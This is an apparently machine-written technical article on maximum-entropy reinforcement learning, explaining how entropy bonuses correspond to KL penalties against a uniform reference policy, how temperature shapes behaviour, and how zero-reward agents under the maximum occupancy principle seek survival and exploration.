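# Uniform and maximum-entropy reference distributions in soft reinforcement learning

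## Entropy, KL divergence and reference policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a decision-maker whose actions change its surroundings, by giving it a numerical reward that scores the result. Soft reinforcement learning, which most papers call maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. Up to a constant, this bonus is a penalty for departing from a fixed pattern of behaviour, the reference policy, which in the standard case gives every available action the same probability. The literature also calls the reference policy a prior, a default policy or a base policy.

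### States, actions and a machine to maintain

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the basic terms. A state s describes the agent's situation, and an action a is something the agent can do in that state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and a reward r(s,a) scores taking action a in state s. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

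If the problem never ends, that sum can grow without limit, so most work multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes discounting as equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ, at every step and whatever the agent does, of entering a state that the agent cannot leave and where all further reward is zero.

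The running example is a controller that maintains a machine. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) adapted it from a textbook on dynamic programming. The state is a whole number x from 1 to 100, and a higher number means a more broken machine. In each of 50 periods, the controller picks an action u from 0 to 9, where 0 means do nothing and 1 to 9 are rising levels of repair. Running the machine costs 0.02x per period and repair costs 0.1u, so the reward is −0.02x − 0.1u. A level 9 repair costs as much as running a machine in state 45 for one period.

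If the controller does nothing, the machine has a 0.9 chance of staying where it is or worsening by up to eight points, and a 0.1 chance of improving by one to nine points. Away from the ends of the scale, the average decline is about 3.1 points per period. Each extra level of repair shifts the probabilities one position towards better condition. There is no discounting, and the machine's condition after the last period carries no cost.

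In a problem like this, if the agent observes the full state and maximizes only reward, some deterministic policy, which takes one fixed action in each state, is always optimal. A stochastic policy can be strictly better only if the objective includes something besides reward.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a probability distribution is. For a policy in a given state,

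H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. (For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum and a probability density replaces the probability.)

Suppose the maintenance controller had only two options, wait and repair. A policy that picks each half the time has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. A policy that waits with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and one that always waits has zero entropy. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which actions they are assigned to, so a policy that repairs with probability 0.9 also has an entropy of 0.325 nats. With all ten repair levels available, the maximum rises to log 10, or 2.303 nats.

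The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, compares a policy with a reference policy π0:

KL(π || π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For a fixed policy, its value depends on the reference. A policy that waits with probability 0.9 and repairs with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.368 nats, against a reference that gives each action probability 0.5. The divergence is zero against a reference that also waits with probability 0.9, and 1.758 nats against one that waits with probability 0.1 and repairs with probability 0.9.

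KL divergence is not symmetric. If the even-odds distribution is the policy and the 0.9 distribution is the reference, the divergence is 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. The divergence becomes infinite when the policy uses an action to which the reference gives zero probability, so a zero in the reference prohibits that action. Todorov accordingly bars his controller from making any transition that could not happen without control. A small positive probability in the reference adds only a finite penalty. If the reference gives an action a probability of 0.001, the divergence for an agent that takes it with certainty is log 1000, or 6.9 nats.

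### The objective and its optimum

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the general objective. The agent maximises the expected sum, over all time steps, of

γ^t × [ r(s,a) − α KL(π || π0) ],

where both π and π0 are the distributions for the current state. The number α, the temperature, is a price: it says how much reward one nat of divergence costs. The more familiar version drops the reference and pays a bonus of αH(π), which changes the total only by a constant when π0 is uniform. Other choices of π0 are common too. Many algorithms, as Levine describes, limit how far each new policy moves from the one before it, so that the agent's own recent behaviour serves as the reference.

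The best policy has a closed form, and a single decision is enough to derive it. Let Q(a) be the value of taking action a, counting the immediate reward and whatever follows. The agent must choose π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)].

Since Q(a) equals α log exp(Q(a)/α), the two sums merge into one:

−α Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / (π0(a) exp(Q(a)/α)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms π0(a) exp(Q(a)/α) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Call their total Z. Dividing each term by Z, and adding back what the division removes, gives

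α log Z − α KL( π || π0 exp(Q/α) / Z ).

The first part does not depend on π. The second part is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

π(a) = π0(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z.

The agent multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by a score that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescales the results to sum to one. Todorov and Levine both derive this policy by completing a KL divergence, while Murphy derives the case of a uniform reference policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

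What remains at the optimum is α log Z, the soft value of the state:

V = α log Σ π0(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

It is the most the agent can expect to earn from that state onwards, net of the charge. Papers that use the entropy bonus write the same expression without π0. For problems with many steps, the soft value of the next state feeds back into the value of the present action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

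Alternating between the two equations converges on the optimal values under mild conditions, as *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) shows for the entropy-bonus version.

They also stress that the objective affects where the agent goes as well as how it acts once there, because V includes future penalties and bonuses. Todorov's paper illustrates this with a small network of junctions, where the reference policy is a random walk. At one junction, all moves are equally good, so the agent can follow the reference without penalty. At another, only one move is good, so the agent has to depart from the random walk and incurs a penalty of 0.6 nats, which makes that junction the worse of the two.

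The formula can be checked by hand on another of Todorov's examples, a coin toss. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The reference is a fair coin, the agent may bias it, and α is 1. The formula gives heads a probability of 0.5e⁻¹ / (0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), which is 0.27, the figure he reports. The expected cost is then 0.269 and the KL penalty is 0.111, for a total of 0.380. Leaving the coin fair has an expected cost of 0.5 and no KL penalty. Forcing tails every time reduces the expected cost to 0 but raises the KL penalty to 0.693, so at this temperature it is worse than leaving the coin fair.

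### What the temperature does

The optimum is easiest to read as a comparison of two actions, a and b:

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π0(a)/π0(b)] + [Q(a) − Q(b)] / α.

The first term on the right comes from the reference and the second from the task. As α approaches zero, the task term dominates. All the probability moves to the best action that has nonzero probability under the reference, with ties split in proportion to the reference probabilities, and the soft value becomes the ordinary maximum of Q. As α grows without limit, the task term vanishes, so the policy becomes the reference policy and the soft value becomes the average of Q under it.

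Only the ratio of value to the temperature α matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on behaviour as dividing α by ten. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports that a badly chosen temperature can degrade performance drastically, and it introduces a method that adjusts α during training to keep the average entropy near a target. Judging how strongly a reference constrains an agent therefore requires knowing the scale of the rewards as well as the value of α.

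The last period of the maintenance problem shows the whole range. The machine's final condition carries no cost, so a repair in that period wastes money, and the ten actions differ in value only by their repair cost, 0.1u. With a uniform reference, the optimal policy is as follows.

| Temperature α | Probability of doing nothing | Average repair level |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
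| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.151 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 4.42 |
| growing without limit | 0.100 | 4.50 |

At α = 1 the controller makes a pointless repair about 85% of the time. This behavior is exactly optimal for the objective, so it is not a training failure. For the full 50 periods, Todorov estimated by simulation that a random policy performs 64% worse than the optimal one, which roughly indicates how poorly a policy can perform at high temperatures. He does not specify what distribution "random" refers to, but the natural reading is uniform over the ten repair levels.

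### Where the entropy term came from

Soft reinforcement learning grew out of work with other aims. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to recover a reward function from demonstrations, and used the principle of maximum entropy to choose which distribution over behaviour to infer from them. They applied the method to drivers' route choices. In control theory, Kappen in 2005 and Todorov soon after used costs that measure departure from how a system moves when left alone (Todorov's "passive dynamics"), largely because such costs make the central equation of optimal control linear and so much easier to solve. Haarnoja and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks with soft Q-learning in 2017. Soft actor-critic followed in 2018, with the aim that the agent should "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". By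 then, the arguments for entropy were that it helps exploration, makes policies more robust to disturbances and modelling errors, and preserves several solutions instead of one. Levine illustrates the last argument with a four-legged robot that earns reward for speed in any direction. Ordinary training produces a robot that runs in one arbitrary direction, whereas the maximum-entropy optimum runs in all of them with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for learning a narrower task. The robustness claim had less support at the time. Levine could point to encouraging robot experiments, but wrote that a detailed theoretical account was still missing.

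Restraint is not among these reasons, although the objective does penalise departures from a reference policy, which can look like a way to restrain the agent. Hussing and colleagues use the uniform policy as an anchor so that separate training runs of the same algorithm end in similar behaviour. Their method, which raises the temperature where value estimates disagree, cut the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude across 18 control tasks. In principle, any fixed anchor shared by every run would serve that purpose, but restraint depends on which policy is the anchor. In the maintenance example, the uniform reference leaves the machine alone in one period out of ten and repairs it in the other nine, whatever its condition. Penalising departures from that reference would therefore push the agent towards frequent repairs, even when the machine doesn't need them.

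## How to find the reference policy in an entropy-regularised objective

An objective with an entropy bonus has no symbol for a reference policy, so readers have to derive which policy the agent is penalised for departing from. The derivation is short and the same for every algorithm in the family, though published formulas put the reference in different places and some omit it.

### The entropy bonus as a KL charge

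Suppose the agent has a finite set of actions, and write |A| for their number. The uniform policy gives each action a probability of 1/|A|. Substituting that into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π || uniform) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + log |A|.

The sum on the right is −H(π), so

H(π) = log |A| − KL(π || uniform).

If a maintenance controller does nothing with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes a level 1 repair, its entropy is 0.325 nats and its KL divergence from the uniform policy over all ten levels is 1.978 nats. The two add up to log 10. An entropy bonus of αH(π) is therefore equivalent to a constant reward of α log |A| at every step, minus α times the policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy.

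For a continuous action in a bounded range, the volume of the range takes the place of the count. The uniform density is 1/Vol(A), and the same substitution gives

H(π) = log Vol(A) − KL(π || uniform).

If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, the volume is 2 and the maximum entropy is 0.693 nats. The entropy of a density can be negative, which looks odd until one converts it. A policy spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of −2.303 nats, which means a divergence of 2.996 nats from uniform. Entropy targets convert in the same way: on this range, a target of −1 nat corresponds to an average divergence of 1.693 nats. (The volume depends on the coordinates in which the designer measures the action, and so does the meaning of "uniform".)

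No uniform distribution exists on an unbounded range, because no constant density integrates to 1 there. The entropy bonus is still defined, but it has no upper bound. Each doubling of a Gaussian policy's standard deviation adds 0.693 nats, so if the reward doesn't depend on the action, the agent can always increase its objective by widening its policy, and no best policy exists. An optimum exists only if the value of extreme actions falls fast enough. The convergence theorem for soft Q-learning by Haarnoja and colleagues therefore assumes that the integral of exp(Q/α) over all actions is finite. With Q = −a², for example, the optimum is a Gaussian with variance α/2, and its shape comes entirely from the reward.

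*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) also requires the action space to be compact (closed and bounded) for the identity to hold. The convergence proof in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) needs both a bounded action space and a bounded divergence.

Papers usually drop the constant that separates an entropy bonus from a KL penalty against the uniform policy, because it can't change which policy is best in a single decision, though it can over many decisions. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) changed one line of a standard Q-learning program that plays Atari games, once to add the entropy bonus and once to add the KL penalty. With a temperature of 0.1, the entropy version did slightly better than the original program, and the KL version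 did worse. The likely reason is that a positive constant at every step rewards the agent for making episodes last longer. They made only two runs per game, so the ranking is tentative, but the incentive to prolong episodes follows from the arithmetic. The constant doesn't change which policy is best when the agent cannot affect the number of steps and every state offers the same number of actions.

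### A procedure for naming the reference

Many objectives combine an entropy bonus with other terms. Four steps are enough to find the reference in them.

1. Decide which terms are the task reward, and set them aside.
2. Add up the coefficients of log π(a|s) in what remains. With the sign reversed, the total is the temperature α.
3. Take any other terms that depend on the action, divide them by α, exponentiate them, and rescale the results to sum to one over the available actions. That distribution is the reference policy. If there are no such terms, the reference is uniform.
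4. Check that the sum or integral used for the rescaling is finite.

*Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) uses an objective whose reference policy isn't obvious. The objective includes an entropy bonus with weight τ and a penalty with weight σ for divergence from a baseline policy, which is often the policy from the previous round of training. The total coefficient of log π is −(τ + σ), and the only other regularisation term is σ times the log of the baseline. The temperature is therefore τ + σ, and the reference is the baseline raised to the power σ/(τ + σ), then rescaled to sum to 1. If the two weights are equal and the baseline assigns probability 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to repairing, the reference assigns 0.75 to waiting and 0.25 to repairing.

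That reference changes during training. Once successive policies coincide, the KL term is zero and only the entropy bonus still regularises the policy, so the lasting reference is uniform. Levine similarly notes that when methods only limit each policy update, every update solves a maximum-entropy problem, but the methods do not ultimately optimise the maximum-entropy objective. Their penalty limits how fast the policy changes without specifying the final policy.

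Some papers print only the solution. In a formula for the optimal policy, the reference is the factor that multiplies the exponential. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes such a solution as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. If the policy is proportional to exp(Q/α) alone, the reference is uniform. In a formula for the soft value, the reference supplies the weights inside the sum, so unweighted exponentials mean a uniform reference. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) gives both versions.

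### Four algorithms

Soft Q-learning has the bare form, with an integral in place of the sum, so its reference is uniform wherever the action range is bounded. Computing the integral exactly is impractical, so Haarnoja and colleagues estimate it from sampled actions. They mention a uniform distribution as one convenient source of samples and the current policy as a better one in high dimensions. The choice does not affect the reference, because dividing each term by its sampling density makes the expected total independent of the sampling distribution.

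*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) identifies the reference policy in soft actor-critic as uniform. Soft actor-critic squashes its latent actions into a bounded range, so the executed actions pass the fourth check. According to the same paper, a non-uniform reference discourages the agent from exploring states where the reference's actions vary little and encourages it to explore states where they vary widely.

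Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise expected reward. Many of them add the gradient of the entropy in the current state. The procedure again gives a uniform reference, but this common form doesn't maximise the full sum of rewards and entropy bonuses, because it ignores how an action affects the entropy of later decisions. Schulman and colleagues liken the KL penalty to mental effort, and the common form counts only the immediate part of that effort. Levine points out that the full version is easier to implement, since it only requires subtracting log π from the reward.

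On Atari, with a temperature of 0.01 and 320 million frames of training, Schulman and colleagues found that the full version scored as well as the common one, or possibly better. This suggests that the choice between them matters little for game scores at low temperatures. It still matters for predicting behaviour, because the common form pulls each decision towards uniform without steering the agent to states where acting uniformly loses little reward.

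In Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, the agent learns Q with the ordinary maximum and then samples actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). The uniform reference affects how the agent acts while learning, but it does not appear in the objective, which is ordinary expected reward.

The mellowmax operator shows its reference openly. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, define it for n action values x as

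mm(x) = (1/ω) log [ (1/n) Σ exp(ωx) ].

"An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning" proposes the mellowmax operator, log((1/n) Σᵢ exp(ω xᵢ)) / ω, where x₁, …, xₙ are the values of the n actions. This is the soft value at temperature 1/ω, and the factor 1/n is the uniform reference. The paper proposes mellowmax because repeated updates with it converge to a single fixed point, whereas updates that average values under a Boltzmann policy can have two fixed points even in a problem with two states.

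For the policy the agent executes, Asadi and Littman choose the highest-entropy policy whose average value equals the mellowmax, which is generally closer to uniform than the KL objective's optimum. With two actions worth 0 and 1 and ω = 1, the mellowmax is 0.620. The KL optimum, as in Todorov's coin toss, takes the better action with probability 0.731. The mellowmax policy takes it with probability only 0.620, as if the temperature were about 2 instead of 1. A reader who takes the temperature from the value formula would therefore underestimate how random the agent is.

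### The uniform prior in Levine's inference model

Levine's tutorial reaches the same objective from another direction, by treating control as a problem of probabilistic inference. Its central device is an optimality variable O for each time step, which is either 1 or 0. The model stipulates that

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a)).

Rewards must not be positive, or the probability of O = 1 would exceed one. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this, and Levine also gives a version without this restriction. In the maintenance problem, all rewards are already negative. With the machine in state 45, doing nothing gives O = 1 a probability of exp(−0.9), or 0.407, and a level 9 repair gives it a probability of exp(−1.8), or 0.165.

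We then suppose that O = 1 at every time step and infer which actions were probably taken. The calculation runs backwards from the last time step. For each state and action, the backward message is the probability that O = 1 from that time step to the end. At the last time step, the message is exp(r). At earlier time steps, it is exp(r) multiplied by the expected message of the next state.

The message for a state alone is an average over actions, weighted by the action prior p(a|s), which is the probability of each action before conditioning on O. Levine sets this prior to 1/|A|. In state 45 in the last period, averaging over the ten repair levels gives a state message of 0.270. By Bayes' rule, the probability of doing nothing is then 0.1 × 0.407 / 0.270 = 0.151, the same as under the KL objective with a uniform reference at α = 1.

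Taking logarithms turns the messages into Q and V, and the averaging into the log of a sum of exponentials. Levine writes V as an integral without the uniform prior's factor of 1/|A|, so the prior no longer appears in the formula. This shifts V by a constant and leaves the policy unchanged. In the example, summing without the factor would give a state message of 2.70, which cannot be a probability.

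When outcomes are random, exact inference also produces a policy that takes risks as though it had some control over luck, because conditioning on success makes both lucky outcomes and good actions more probable. A controller that reasoned this way would overestimate the machine's chance of improving by itself. Levine avoids this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy adapt, which gives the usual objective of expected reward plus entropy.

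Levine writes that the uniform action prior "does not actually introduce any loss of generality", because the reward can absorb any other prior. The prior can also be kept separate. In *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control*, Ha, Park and colleagues (2020) build a similar model in which the reward depends only on the state and the formula includes an explicit action prior.

### Moving a reference into the reward

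The claim is easy to check at a fixed temperature. Splitting the logarithm in the KL charge gives

−α KL(π || π0) = αH(π) + α Σ π(a) log π0(a).

The last sum is an average over the agent's actions, so it is equivalent to an extra reward of α log π0(a) for taking action a. In every state, the objective with reward r + α log π0 and an ordinary entropy bonus therefore equals the objective with reward r and a KL penalty against π0, with no constant left over.

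Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, write the general objective as r − log π + log π0, so log π0 can be treated as an extra reward simply by grouping it with r. Gupta, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs*, apply this to an online shop that chooses among search algorithms. Their reference policy gives one preferred action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. The extra reward is then a penalty on every action, and it grows as the action's reference probability shrinks.

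Levine's claim therefore holds for any reference with full support (one that gives every action some probability) if the temperature stays fixed. The altered reward depends on that temperature. Suppose a controller can wait or repair, the reference π0 waits with probability 0.9, and the original reward for repairing is 0.5 higher than for waiting. At α = 1, the alteration lowers the reward for repairing by log 9, or 2.197, relative to waiting. The table compares two agents as α changes. One has a KL penalty against π0, and the other has an entropy bonus and keeps the reward as altered at α = 1.

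| Temperature α | Probability of repair, KL charge against π0 | Probability of repair, reward altered at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.00000004 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.458 |

Cutting α to 0.1 makes the agent with the KL penalty repair more often and the agent with the altered reward repair less often. The KL penalty for departing from the reference falls with α, so the penalty for repairing is only 0.22. This is less than the repair is worth, so the agent usually repairs. In the altered reward, the penalty stays at 2.197, and the lower temperature only makes the agent avoid repairing more consistently.

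The optimum for the altered reward is proportional to exp[(r + log π0)/0.1], which equals π0¹⁰ exp(10r). The effective reference is therefore π0 to the tenth power, renormalised, and it chooses repair about once in 3.5 billion decisions. Mild preferences also become strong, so a reference that waits with probability 0.6 becomes one that waits with probability 0.983. Raising α flattens the effective reference towards uniform, as the last row shows.

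A second distortion arises if the reference differs between states. Renormalising π0¹⁰ leaves a state-dependent term, α log Σ π0(a)¹⁰. At α = 0.1 this term is −0.105 in a state where the reference is 0.9 to 0.1, and −0.624 in a state where it is even. The agent therefore gets about 0.52 more per step in the first state than in the second, which gives it an incentive to stay where the reference is concentrated on one action. The original KL objective doesn't contain this incentive.

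It is easy to make a mistake when moving the reference policy π0 into the reward and also folding the temperature α into the reward's scale. The correct order is to divide the task reward by α first and then add log π0. Adding log π0 before dividing raises the reference to the power 1/α, because the division applies to log π0 as well. If the reward is not rescaled, the added term is α log π0, and an algorithm that adjusts α during training has to recompute it at every adjustment.

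A deterministic reference fails even at a fixed temperature. If π0 always does nothing, the extra reward for any repair is α log 0, which is minus infinity. Levine's probability model can represent this by setting the probability of O = 1 to zero after a repair. A learning algorithm that needs finite rewards cannot use an infinite penalty, and any finite penalty leaves repairs some probability. At α = 1, a penalty of 16.0 on each of the nine repair levels keeps their combined reference probability to one in a million. At α = 10, the same penalty gives them a combined probability of 64%. A designer who wants to rule repairs out would do better to remove them from the action set.

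Levine's claim thus means that a uniform prior doesn't limit which policies the model can represent. An algorithm written for entropy bonuses can serve any full-support reference if the designer adds the extra reward. A designer who specifies only the task reward has chosen the uniform reference, but the equations don't show this choice because 1/|A| cancels. Galashov and colleagues found the motives for entropy regularisation reasonable but called the choice of a uniform reference "less obvious", particularly in large or high-dimensional action spaces. They instead trained a reference alongside the agent and withheld goal-related information from it so that it would capture generally useful habits. This sped up learning considerably on some tasks.

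No amount of behaviour observed at one temperature can separate the reference from the reward, because the policy depends only on their combination. Varying the temperature α separates them in a single decision. The part of the log ratio of two actions' probabilities that stays fixed as α changes belongs to the reference.

### Whether the uniform prior is a belief

Because the reference policy is called a "prior", one could also defend a uniform one as an expression of ignorance, since the agent has no reason to favour any action before it has learned anything. This defence works only if the inference in Levine's model is about something unknown. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) argue that it is not, because the formula p(O = 1) = exp(r) ignores epistemic uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about how its environment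 works. The resulting "posteriors" can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true probability that an action is optimal.

Their example is a chain of L states. At each state the agent can move right for a small negative reward or leave the chain for zero reward. The final state gives the same reward in every episode, either +1 or −1. Both are equally likely initially, and one visit reveals which it is. A Bayes-optimal agent, which accounts for the value of this information, goes straight to the end in the first episode. Soft Q-learning moves right with probability 0.5 at every state, because the expected reward at the end is zero and its formula does not include the value of information. The expected number of episodes before it reaches the end grows at least in proportion to 2 to the power L, which is on the order of a million for 20 states.

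Tarbouriech and colleagues accept that algorithms of this type perform well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. Their objection doesn't affect the entropy-KL identity, but it does weaken the reading of 1/|A| as a belief about which actions are good. They instead place the prior on the unknown environment and ask how probable it is that the optimal policy visits each state and takes each action there.

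Gupta and colleagues offer a different Bayesian interpretation, with a prior over whole policies, but it doesn't support the argument from ignorance either. If every policy is equally probable beforehand, their most probable policy is the one that maximises reward, with no entropy bonus. A KL penalty arises only from a prior that favours policies close to a chosen action distribution. Under this interpretation, an entropy bonus amounts to a definite preference for near-random policies.

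It is safer to read the uniform prior as part of the objective's penalty on actions, because it doesn't change with evidence as a belief would. If a thousand periods of data showed that level 9 repairs never helped the machine, Q and the policy would change, but the reference probability of level 9 would still be one in ten.

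## How to work out what the agent does when the task gives no reward

The reference policy alone doesn't show how an agent behaves over many steps when only the regulariser guides it. To find out, we can run a zero-reward test. We set every task reward to zero, including penalties and completion bonuses, but keep the transition probabilities, the actions available in each state, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. We then solve for the optimal policy. Any purpose in the resulting behaviour comes from the regulariser, because the task gives no reward.

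### Where the entropy bonus and the KL charge part ways

With a KL penalty, we can tell without calculation that an agent with no task reward does best by following the reference policy. The KL divergence is never negative, so the agent's total return, including the penalty, cannot exceed zero, and it reaches zero by following the reference in every state it visits. The agent therefore acts uniformly at random in any environment if the reference is uniform, and does nothing if the reference is inaction.

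An entropy bonus also makes the uniform policy optimal in simple cases. In a single decision, the uniform policy has the highest entropy. Over many steps, it remains optimal if every state offers the same number of actions, n, and the episode never ends. Each state is then worth α ln n / (1 − γ), so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. The uniform policy is also optimal in the maintenance problem, because every state offers ten repair levels and the episode always lasts 50 periods.

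Language-model training is close to this case because the model picks each token from the same vocabulary. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that an entropy bonus can degrade the model's policy into a uniform distribution, and that long outputs make training more sensitive to the bonus's weight.

The two objectives favor different behavior when states have different numbers of actions, or when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. At every step, the entropy bonus includes a term that the KL penalty lacks, α ln|A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions in state s. This term acts like a reward for being in states with more actions. It is zero in a state with one action, because ln 1 is zero, and it is also zero after the episode ends.

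Suppose an agent has nine actions in every state and a discount factor of 0.99. Acting uniformly forever gives α ln 9, or about 2.197α, per step, for a discounted total of 2.197α / 0.01, or about 220α. Under the KL penalty, the same behavior is worth zero, the same as ending immediately.

For example, suppose one of the nine actions ends the episode and the other eight return the agent to the same state. The KL agent picks the ending action with probability 1/9, so its episodes last nine decisions on average. The entropy agent can avoid that action and still choose evenly among the other eight, which lowers its entropy by only ln 9 − ln 8, or 0.118 nats, per step. Its value is 208α, and it picks the ending action about once in 10⁹⁰ decisions. The ending action would need a completion reward of 217.5α to be as likely as each of the others.

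Changing the temperature α does not alter the zero-reward policy. Without reward, every value is proportional to α, and the formula for the optimal policy divides by α, so α cancels. A low temperature makes the survival incentive small compared with the task reward, but where the task reward is zero, the incentive determines behaviour at any temperature.

### The maximum occupancy principle

The most detailed study of zero-reward behaviour is *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, in which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) present a theory of why animals move and explore. They propose that an agent's goal is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and call this the maximum occupancy principle. Under this principle, food and other conventional rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

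The objective is the expected sum, over all time steps, of

γ^t × [ αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s,a) ].

H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's action, and H(S′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state after that action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets these conditions: an unlikely path must count for more than a likely one, the measure must vary smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path must equal the sum over its steps. In most of their experiments, α is 1 and β is 0. The objective is then ordinary soft reinforcement learning with the reward set to zero, as they note in their appendix.

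The main test is a grid of four rooms, each five cells by five, joined by small openings. Each room has a food source in the corner farthest from its openings. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay put, but it cannot choose to walk into a wall. It loses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 100 units, and gains a fixed amount at a food source. Once its energy reaches zero, it must stay where it is forever. With 104 cells and 101 energy levels there are 10,504 states, few enough to solve for the optimal policy numerically.

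They compared the occupancy agent with two others. A random walker picked uniformly from the available actions. A reward seeker earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive, plus a food reward 100,000 times smaller to break ties. To make the reward seeker's behaviour variable, they had it take a random action 45% of the time, the rate at which it survived about as long as the occupancy agent.

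Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms. It also visited every cell, except when food gave little energy. The reward seeker spent most of its time near one food source. The random walker died before it had visited much of the grid. When the occupancy agent ran low on energy, it headed for food with almost no randomness.

An upper bound on the entropy bonus the agent can collect explains the switch. With five units of energy and no further meals, it can collect at most 10.8α before it dies. With 100 units, it can collect up to 139α. A step taken with certainty gives up at most 2.2α, so the agent gains many times more from reaching food than it loses by walking directly there. It goes to the food for the additional steps that eating allows, since the corner cell offers only four actions and therefore less entropy than cells with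 more actions.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also varied the size of the agent's energy store. Agents with small stores ate often, and agents with large stores mostly ignored the food. The curve of eating frequency against store size closely resembled the curve of eating frequency against temperature for a soft reinforcement learning agent rewarded for eating. An observer who recorded only how often the agent ate could therefore mistake a zero-reward agent for one trained to eat.

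### Replacing the entropy with a KL charge

In the same appendix, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues replaced the entropy with the negative KL divergence from a uniform policy. The resulting agent was a random walker, as the zero-reward argument predicts. It was equally attracted to living and dead states, and it died very quickly. They call such a penalty "self-defeating" for their purposes because it cancels the preference for keeping future options open, which they want to study.

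A further comparison separates two incentives that the entropy bonus combines. In the original grid, cells beside a wall offer fewer actions, so the agent has a reason to prefer open floor as well as a reason to stay alive. Giving every living state nine actions removes the first reason and leaves the second. The occupancy agent's behaviour changed, whereas the KL agent's optimal policy cannot depend on the count. (How far a designer can shift behaviour by adding actions to a state is a separate test.)

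The appendix also notes that the KL agent would seek survival if the reference spread its probability over nine actions even in the dead state, where only one is possible. The agent would then incur a penalty of α ln 9 per step after death, and the objective would become equivalent to the entropy bonus. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find it hard to justify a reference that includes impossible actions. Still, the case shows that to predict the result, a reader has to check what value the program assigns after an episode ends as well as which regulariser it uses.

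A follow-up, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), explicitly sets that value to zero for every zero-energy state. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and it cannot see whether food is present until it arrives. It switches between seeking food and exploring according to its energy and its beliefs about the food. Under two rival objectives, active inference and empowerment, the agent mostly stayed around a single source. Active inference favours states that match set preferences and resolve uncertainty, and empowerment favours states where the agent has most influence over what it will observe.

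### Behaviour in richer environments

The agent's behaviour looks even more deliberate in other experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. In one, the agent is a mouse that shares a grid with a cat, one food source and an obstacle. The mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It circled in both directions about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. When it had plenty of energy, the mouse ran from the cat, but it risked capture to eat when close to starving.

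They also trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero. An episode ended if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay upright and walk about, sometimes jumping or spinning. When they added an energy store and a food source, it went straight to the food and wandered freely afterwards. The experiment used a standard learning algorithm and a neural network, so the effect does not depend on solving a small problem exactly.

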